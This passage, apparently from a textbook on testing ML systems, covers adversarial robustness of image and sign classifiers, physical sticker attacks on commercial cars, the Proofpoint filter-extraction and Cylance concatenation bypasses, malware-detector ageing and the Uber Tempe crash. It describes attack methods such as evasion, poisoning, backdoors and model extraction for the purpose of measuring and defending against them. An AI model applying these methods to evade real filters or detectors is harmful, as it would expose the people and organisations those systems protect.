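For each number in the image, the gradient ∇L shows whether raising it would raise the loss. The search moves every number by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, and the clip (the "projection") returns any that have moved further than ε to within that limit. Another clip keeps the brightness values valid. The method is called gradient "descent" even though it increases the loss. The search can get stuck, so careful testers run it for many steps from many random starting points.

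If PGD finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on the original image. If it finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak. An attack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a verifier of the kind used on ACAS Xu gives a lower limit.

The lower and upper limits on a network's robust accuracy are sometimes close. Ladner and colleagues report on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 57.19%. At ε = 8/255, a verifier proved it robust on 35.49% of the 10,000 test images and timed out on another 1.34%, so its true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. They also compare two networks at ε = 2/255. The verifier proved the narrower one robust on 66.04% of images and timed out on 6.58%. It proved the wider one robust on 60.28% but timed out on 14.33%, so the wider network could be more robust.

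### Weak attacks and inflated scores

If a developer adds a step that rounds the brightness values before they reach the network, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, although the adversarial examples may all still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of their methods left a step like the rounding in place but treated it as a smooth function when calculating the gradient.

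One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition has 60 artificial instances, some with counterexamples that its creators designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on PGD for this search, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, was an attempt to standardise the test. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing bad settings. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one uses no gradients at all. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also records a lower score when somebody finds a better attack. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, as of 2 April 2026:

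| Model or defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to the top entry (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
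| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Restricted hidden space (2019) | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |

The ordinary model classifies almost 95% of the photographs correctly but is robust on none. Adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and train the model on the altered copies, raised robust accuracy to 44% by 2018 but noticeably lowered clean accuracy. The top entry has regained most of the lost clean accuracy, with the help of 300 million additional synthetic training images. On about a fifth of all test images, it classifies the original correctly but an attacker can still change its answer. These results are for a set with ten classes. On a similar set with 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench in early April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

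AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. MeanSparse would rank first under AutoAttack, but an attack that works around its added component makes it score below the model it was meant to improve. The neural ODE defence loses seven points when tested on altered images made to attack a different model. Buyers should therefore ask vendors which attack produced a robust accuracy figure, and whether anyone tried to design an attack for that particular model.

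### Fog, blur and foreign signs

Most of the bad images that a car's camera takes are accidental. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C (2019) to test how well classifiers handle such images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to a standard set of photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and the pixelation on which D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did so badly. The score is an average over the corrupted pictures, whereas robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the classifier gets even one of its 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered copies wrong.

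Robustness to adversarial attacks only partly predicts robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training helps with noise and blur but makes models worse on fog and low contrast. Their explanation is that it makes a model rely less on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy, and more on the broad patterns of light and dark that fog changes. Sign-reading models have to work in fog, so a tester would have to measure both kinds of robustness.

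Good results on one set of corruptions don't necessarily carry over to another. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie built a successor to ImageNet-C with deliberately different corruptions, and several training methods that had done well on the original did much worse on the new set. Another successor, ImageNet-3DCC (2022), uses the depth of the scene to make fog thicker with distance, which is closer to what a driver sees.

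A model can also misclassify clear pictures from another country. Ladner and colleagues describe three traffic-sign networks trained on German signs. The creators of two of them also tested their networks on Belgian and Chinese photographs, using only the classes of sign that exist in the German set. The first network's accuracy was 96.45% on German signs, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones. The second was slightly less accurate on German signs (95.28%) but more accurate on Chinese ones (83.90%). A manufacturer choosing between the two by testing only on German photographs would have picked the less accurate one for China, and changing the value of ε would not have corrected this.

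### The traffic-sign verification benchmark

No tool in the 2026 competition could prove anything about these same networks. They are binary networks, in which the weights, the signals between neurons or both can only be +1 or −1. This makes them small, and they need little computing power, which is useful in a car. All of the third network's parameters are binary, and its accuracy on unaltered images is only 81.54%.

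For each network, the benchmark's creators picked three random test images of German traffic signs and asked whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. They give no unit, but these must be steps on a scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a limit of 1 would already allow any image. This gave 45 instances, and each tool had eight minutes per instance.

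α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. Nine remained unresolved. The tools can't take all the blame for the lack of proofs, then, because at most nine of the 45 properties could be true. The differences between the tools are also a reminder of how much a robustness estimate depends on the search. Binary networks are full of steps that work like the rounding step above, so a plain gradient gives little guidance.

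The results don't state which sizes of change were left unresolved, but the running times suggest that the instances are listed in order of size. If so, eight of the nine unresolved instances are at the smallest change, a single step of brightness, and all nine images have a counterexample within five steps, or 2% of the brightness range. Nine images are very few, and binary networks are unusual. Still, the networks have a clean accuracy of up to 96%, and changes that nobody would see can make them misread signs.

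### Stickers on real signs

An attacker by the roadside can put stickers on a sign but can't adjust each pixel in a car's camera image by 2%. A sticker covers a small part of the sign but changes the pixels there by far more than any ε in the tests above, and it has to work from many distances and angles. A model's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a sticker.

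*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) describes a method for altering a sign so that a classifier mislabels it from many different views. The researchers optimised one pattern against many views at once and restricted it to a few rectangles that could pass for graffiti. When they applied the pattern to a real stop sign with black and white stickers, their classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier was their own, so they could calculate its gradients, and it received only the part of the picture that contained the sign. A car's system first has to use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene.

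Researchers soon began testing commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign classifier. The attack used altered speed-limit signs in real driving, without access to the car's model. In 2020 the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in some older Teslas read the sign as 85 mph, and a car on automatic cruise control started to speed up.

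### Tests on four commercial cars

These demonstrations showed that such attacks can work, but each involved one or two systems. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often the attacks work. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They disclose only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

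The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2, which comes from the same line of work as the 2018 stickers, SIB and FTE. Since manufacturers keep their models secret, the researchers designed the stickers on two public detectors and hoped that they would also work on the cars. This is called a transfer attack, and it is probably the most realistic threat model for an attacker without inside knowledge. One car could display only stop signs, two could display only speed limits, and one could display both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this made 30 set-ups.

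The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. For each set-up, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 set-ups and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. Its overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

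The transfer rates in the original papers also did not predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest reported rate (89.8%) and had even fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its set-ups here. RP2, with a reported rate of only 18.9%, succeeded in one. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain these results, since the reproduced versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

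The 6.67% figure may be unreliable. With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would still fail every time in one case out of eight. The tests also took place in ideal weather and at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so each car had far longer than usual to recognise the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, since it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

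### Cars that remember signs

While looking for the reason, Wang and colleagues discovered that some cars store the signs they have seen. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars keep it until they pass the sign's location.

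This changes the relation between the model's score and the system's behaviour. To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To make the car see a fake sign, it has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities of success are

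hiding: pⁿ
faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the classifier at each of five independent moments. Hiding a sign, which must work at all five, succeeds about 3% of the time, while faking a sign, which must work only once, succeeds about 97% of the time. A tester who averaged over video frames would report 50% for both.

The independence assumption is too simple because successive frames look much alike. Stickers that work in one frame will often work in the next, so hiding is easier than the formula implies. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored some earlier attacks with memory taken into account, the attacks' success rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

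It is less clear that memory explains the rooftop results. The one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign display, and the only car the attacks fooled had sign memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones, or the manufacturers may have trained them on a wider range of damaged signs.

A car that keeps a real stop sign in memory after one glimpse will do the same with a fake one, so someone could fool it by showing it a printed sign for only a second. Memory therefore makes missed signs rarer but false detections more persistent, and a single robustness score for the detector can't reflect both effects.

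### From a missed sign to a collision

The tests on the roof measured what the cars displayed. Whether a missed sign leads to a collision depends on how the driver or the car uses that information. In a car that only shows signs on the dashboard, an attentive driver will still see the stop sign, since the stickers don't hide it from people. The same error is much more dangerous if the driver relies on the display, or if the car uses the sign reading to set its speed, as in the McAfee test. A fake sign can also do harm, for example by making a car brake suddenly in front of a lorry.

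An attacker's other options also matter. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can just remove it. This would endanger human drivers too, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker might still prefer stickers, because passers-by may take them for graffiti and leave them there for weeks.

A risk estimate would need at least the number of people likely to try this, the share of cars that a given sticker fools at normal speeds, and how often the driver or another part of the system corrects the error. The tests on four cars give a rough idea of the second, though only at 5 mph in good light. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures none of these. It can still help a developer choose between two training methods, if the attack used to measure it was strong.

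## Email and malware filters: measuring security against an attacker

An email filter scores each incoming message for signs of spam or fraud, and a malware detector scores program files for signs of malicious code. Both are narrow models, and some people earn money by getting past them. Spammers rewrite messages that get blocked, whereas the fog that obscures road signs doesn't change in response to a car's sign-reading model. A security test therefore has to measure how a model performs against attackers who adapt to it.

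### Threat models

A robustness requirement describes a set of inputs, while a security requirement starts from a threat model, which should include limits on the attacker's resources. For a malware detector, the requirement might be that an attacker who has no copy of the detector, but can submit 500 files and see the score for each, gets at most 5% of their malicious programs past it. A detector that meets this requirement might exceed the 5% limit if the attacker could submit a million files.

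A limit like the 8/255 for pixel values makes less sense for malware. Image researchers keep changes small so that a person would still see the same stop sign. Users don't read a program's raw bytes, so an attacker can add several megabytes to it. The main restriction is that the program must still run and do its damage.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers in a similar way. An attacker may want to make the model useless for everybody (a breakdown of availability), get a particular wrong answer (a violation of integrity), or learn secrets about the model or its training data (a loss of privacy). A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it, and gray-box attackers fall in between.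 NIST lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the model's source code, and the inputs the model receives in use, and the ability to send queries.

### What testers measure for each attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model misclassifies it | Share of altered inputs that pass, at a fixed number of queries or amount of change |
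| Poisoning | Plants examples in the training data, or tampers with the model | Extra errors for a given share of planted examples, overall or on chosen targets |
| Model extraction | Builds a copy from the model's answers | How often the copy agrees with the original, at a fixed number of queries |
| Privacy attacks on training data | Infers facts about the training data from the model's outputs | Share of training records identified, at a low false positive rate |

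NIST also classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, because researchers in this field use "privacy" to cover confidential information about the model as well as about the people in its data.

An evasion rate means little without the number of queries the attacker made, since an attacker with unlimited attempts may eventually evade the filter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

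Poisoning a model's training data can cause errors broadly or only on inputs the attacker chooses. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam with words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on it began to flag legitimate messages. Standard accuracy tests would detect this damage but would probably miss a backdoor, where the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. Testers therefore have to measure errors on triggered inputs separately.

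Attackers have tried poisoning on real services that learned continuously from new submissions. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Others submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, to try to make it misclassify that family.

The best-known attack on training data is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. In some settings, such as a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this attack. In a test on 1,000 records from the training set and 1,000 others, an attack might correctly pick out 50 members, wrongly pick out one non-member and guess on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be only about 51%, even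 though it exposed 50 people with near certainty. Testers can report this result as a 5% detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Differential privacy limits such attacks by adding noise, so that no single record has much effect on the result. In its basic form, it guarantees that an attack's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack can find at most 0.27% of the records used in training. Developers often choose a much larger ε to keep results accurate. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes e^ε more than 300 million, so the formula alone puts almost no limit on the detection rate. Testers can also plant artificial records in the training data and measure how easily an attack can detect them.

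### Proofpoint: a copy built from exposed scores

Proofpoint's email filter for companies wrote some of its scores into message headers, the technical lines of an email that most readers never see. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model and use it to craft emails that scored well. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded the real filter this way. Their black-box attack combined extraction with evasion, and the copy only had to be accurate enough to test emails on.

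A filter's score is far more useful to an attacker than its verdict. An attacker who changes one word and sees only "blocked" again learns very little, but if they can see that the score moved slightly closer to passing, they know to keep that change and try another.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that the problem affected all versions of its Email Protection product but disputed its importance. The company said the score was an interim result from a spam engine, which the product did not use directly to block spam and did not use at all to detect malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy of the filter would soon be out of date. The company still advised customers to check a setting that could let scores reach outsiders, and said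 they could remove the scores from the headers altogether. The response does not report how many crafted messages passed the filter, so the loss of protection is hard to judge.

### Cylance: a bias towards a video game

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published an analysis showing that the detector was biased towards a popular video game. Skylight's researchers added harmless material from the game to malicious programs without rewriting them, and the detector classified most of them as benign. SC Media attributed the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

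The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85% across all the malicious files that Skylight tested. Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. The difference matters less than it seems because an attacker usually needs to get only one program through. If three different programs each have an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one will pass 87.5% of the time.

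BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July that the bypass was not universal, because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular method but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for similar attacks. It inferred this from other areas, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence about program files. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy explained that a thorough repair would mean relying less on text strings, retraining the model and validating it again. That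 is much more work than sending customers a signature, which describes a known malicious file so that traditional antivirus products can recognise it.

### Why ordinary test scores missed these faults

In a random sample of program files, almost every file that contains material from the game will be the game itself, so treating such files as safe reduces false alarms and raises the detector's score. Malware containing the same material appears in the sample only if someone has already tried the attack. Similarly, a spam filter's accuracy on stored mail does not show that outsiders can see its scores.

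Random splits also hide how malware detectors become less accurate over time. Malware comes in families of related programs, so if developers split several years of files at random, most test files have relatives in the training data, including newer ones that a detector in use could not have learned from.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on two published malware detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It scored them by F1, which combines positive predictive value P and sensitivity S as 2PS/(P + S). The baggage model, with a P of 15% and an S of 90%, would score only 0.26. The detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, but 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. A larger study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also titled *TESSERACT*,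 used 259,230 apps from a five-year period and found falls from 0.85 to 0.47 and from 0.84 to 0.36.

Both studies set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector can do well by telling old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

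The last rule has a large effect on scores. One of Pendlebury and colleagues' detectors, trained on a set that was 90% malware, scored 0.96 on later apps when 90% of them were malware, but 0.30 when 10% were. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the test set that was 90% malware.

These detectors went two to four years without retraining, which few vendors would allow. Kan and colleagues also found that detectors for Windows and PDF files aged less. For example, *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 score of a detector based on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 when the test files were about 18 months newer.

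Program files are hard to date accurately. Windows programs carry a compilation date, but anyone can change it, and some ordinary build tools replace it with an arbitrary value. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) found that only 22% of the Windows files in a recent test set had a compilation date within 30 days of their first appearance on VirusTotal. They also trained models to put files in order of first appearance, and none produced a useful ordering. A fair test over time therefore needs dates from an outside record, which many academic researchers can't get.

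### Results on newer malware benchmarks

That test set is part of EMBER2024, a collection of 3.2 million files in six formats. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about 9% of the alarms from a detector with those rates will be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks require a false positive rate below 0.1%.

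They also built a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. They scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.57 on the challenge files mixed with benign ones.

Part of this drop occurs because the measure falls when positives are rarer, and malware makes up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge mixture. But the detector still scored 0.90 in another test where less than 1% of the mixture was malware, using 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. The challenge files themselves must therefore be much harder to detect.

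Even this benchmark leaves out the most successful attackers. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it on a later scan, and benign if none did. Malware that every product still missed would count as benign, and a detector that caught it would lose points.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, all from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on newer files and against three black-box attacks, each with up to 500 queries per program. The first two columns of scores below are F1. The last is the share of altered programs that the detector still caught, averaged over alterations of increasing size.

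| Detector | Ordinary test | Files dated 2019–2022 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT, decision trees on features chosen by engineers | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network on raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, a neural network on raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier adapted to program files | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

A buyer could not choose between EmberGBDT and MalConv from the ordinary test alone. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert-chosen features are still very useful, although BBDnn, which uses none, did almost as well under attack.

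The newer files came from a different collection, so ageing may not explain the whole drop on them. Ponte and colleagues also had to rely on compilation dates. They discarded the implausible ones, but Raff and Kapoor's results suggest that many of the remaining dates could be wrong.

Six versions of MalConv came with mathematical guarantees against small alterations, but such guarantees are of little use when the attacker can add megabytes of data. All six did worse under attack than the ordinary version, scoring 0.05 to 0.14, even though they faced only attacks designed for other models.

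Retraining helps with ageing but does little against attacks. In *REPLICANT* (2026), retraining with newly labelled files raised a detector's F1 score over time from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100, but white-box attackers still succeeded 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9%. Adversarial training cut their success rate to almost zero but raised the F1 score over time only to 29.5. A method that combined the two raised the score to 49.0 and cut the attackers' success rate to 0.6%. Frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to poison the training data, as it did at Gmail and VirusTotal.

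### From a missed file to a compromised network

A malicious email that passes the filter does no harm until somebody opens the attachment or follows the link. The malware then has to get past the detector on that computer. Skylight's modified samples included Zeus and Dridex, which steal banking passwords, and Gh0stRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Once malware like this is running, the attacker can use stolen passwords to reach other computers, and eventually the servers that hold the company's data and backups.

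An attacker who learns to bypass the filter and the detector can infect far more computers. Suppose an attacker sends 200 malicious emails to a company. The filter stops 99% of them, staff open a tenth of the rest, and the detector blocks 95% of the programs in the opened emails. On average, this leads to 0.01 infected computers. If the attacker has practised until half of the emails pass the filter and half of the programs pass the detector, the average rises to five, which is 500 times higher.

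Other defences may still stop the attack. BlackBerry pointed out that its product also controlled scripts and protected memory, and the CERT Coordination Center advised customers to scan downloads at the network or mail server as well.

Vassilev and colleagues state that neither the Proofpoint nor the Cylance finding led to attacks in the wild. However, some attacks using the Cylance method could have gone unnoticed, because a successful one would not have triggered the detector.

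### Scoring and disclosure

Security researchers normally tell a company about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight didn't do this. Cylance learned of the problem on the day of publication and released its patch three days later.

The main public catalogue of software flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Its entries usually come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under a separate system, CVSS. The CVE entry for the Proofpoint flaw has a score of 3.7, or "low". *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the copy of the entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists a score of 4.3, or "medium", under an older version of CVSS. The 3.7 reflects a small loss of confidential information and no loss of integrity, so it covers the exposed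 filter scores but not the malicious emails that someone might deliver using them.

The Cylance flaw has no CVE number, and the CERT Coordination Center left the severity fields in its notice blank. This is odd, because the flaw let unskilled attackers evade the detector at least half the time. The flaw does appear in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as an adversarial example.

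Vulnerability records usually identify a flaw by product and version. This works for a programming error, which stays fixed until somebody changes the code. But a detector that has been fixed could learn a similar bias from new data when it is retrained, even if its code stays the same. The vendor would have to repeat the attack on each new model to know whether the fault is still fixed.

### Easier routes for attackers

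Some security experts object that this kind of testing concentrates on attacks that few criminals use. Criminals often find it easier to trick an employee into giving away a password, or to use an old flaw in software that nobody has updated.

There is some evidence for this. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, rather than using optimisation methods like those in research papers.

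This sample can't show how common more sophisticated attacks are, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently labeled harmless and left out. Simple attacks are still attacks on the model. Skylight's method was also simple once the researchers had found the bias. They added part of a video game to the malware, which worked on most of the files they tried. A detector that misses such files has failed, even if it does well against more sophisticated attacks. The evidence therefore supports testing simple attacks first more than it supports not testing at all.

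## The Uber crash in Tempe: a case missing from the specification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. None of the car's sensors had failed, and nobody had tried to fool its software.

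The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) detected objects around the car. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted where it would go, and planned the car's path accordingly. It based each prediction on the object's past positions and a "goal" that depended on the object's class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

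### The last six seconds

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. These are the main steps in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
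| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

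Each time the class changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction showed her walking into the SUV's path, although the sensors had recorded her moving across the road for four seconds. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

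The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding its limit of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity). Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

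A car travelling at speed v needs a deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact, so it needed about 0.85 g to stop in time. Police estimated that it could brake at up to 0.92 g on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but if it had reached full braking 0.3 seconds after that point, the impact speed would have been around 20 mph.

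The operator was looking down for most of this time. Her phone was streaming a television show at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked that way for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records contain no such activity. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

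### Separating the failures

The classifier failed at its own job, which was to recognise a pedestrian. An ordinary accuracy test can measure this kind of shortfall.

The specification also omitted pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which happens on real roads. The NTSB isn't entirely consistent about the effect. In one passage, it attributes the wrong classifications to the absence of a crosswalk. In a more detailed passage, it explains that the software could recognise pedestrians but did not assign the goal of crossing to those away from a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if the classification had stayed the same. Counting classification errors would not reveal an omission like this, and software that met every written requirement could pass verification but still fail validation.

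The rest of the system handled the classifier's errors badly. Uber's engineers knew that a developmental classifier would make mistakes, yet the system discarded the evidence that an object was moving whenever the object's class changed, and its emergency rules ruled out hard braking when a collision was already unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

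Programming the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere would not have saved Herzberg by itself, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her past positions might have saved her, since they showed her moving across the lanes however she was classified. After the crash, Uber made both changes, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

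The omission probably mattered most because of its effect on testing. If Uber had required its software to avoid people crossing anywhere on the route, testers would have needed to stage such crossings, at night and with people pushing things. They would then have had a good chance of seeing the unstable classifications and lost tracking history on a test track.

### Methods for finding missing cases

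To find situations that a specification leaves out, engineers can start with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which an automated system should work. Uber allowed testing in Tempe by day and night, but only on non-highway routes it had mapped in advance, at speeds of up to 45 mph, and without heavy rain or snow. The crash happened on a mapped route with a 45 mph limit, on a dry road with street lighting, so the car was inside its domain.

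These conditions covered the road and the weather, but not what other people might do. At the crash site, a brick path in the central reservation looked like a walkway, though there were signs against using it to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch over 24 hours in June 2018, although a nearby event may have raised the number. Anyone who had described the domain by watching the street, rather than from a map of lanes and signals, would probably have included people crossing there.

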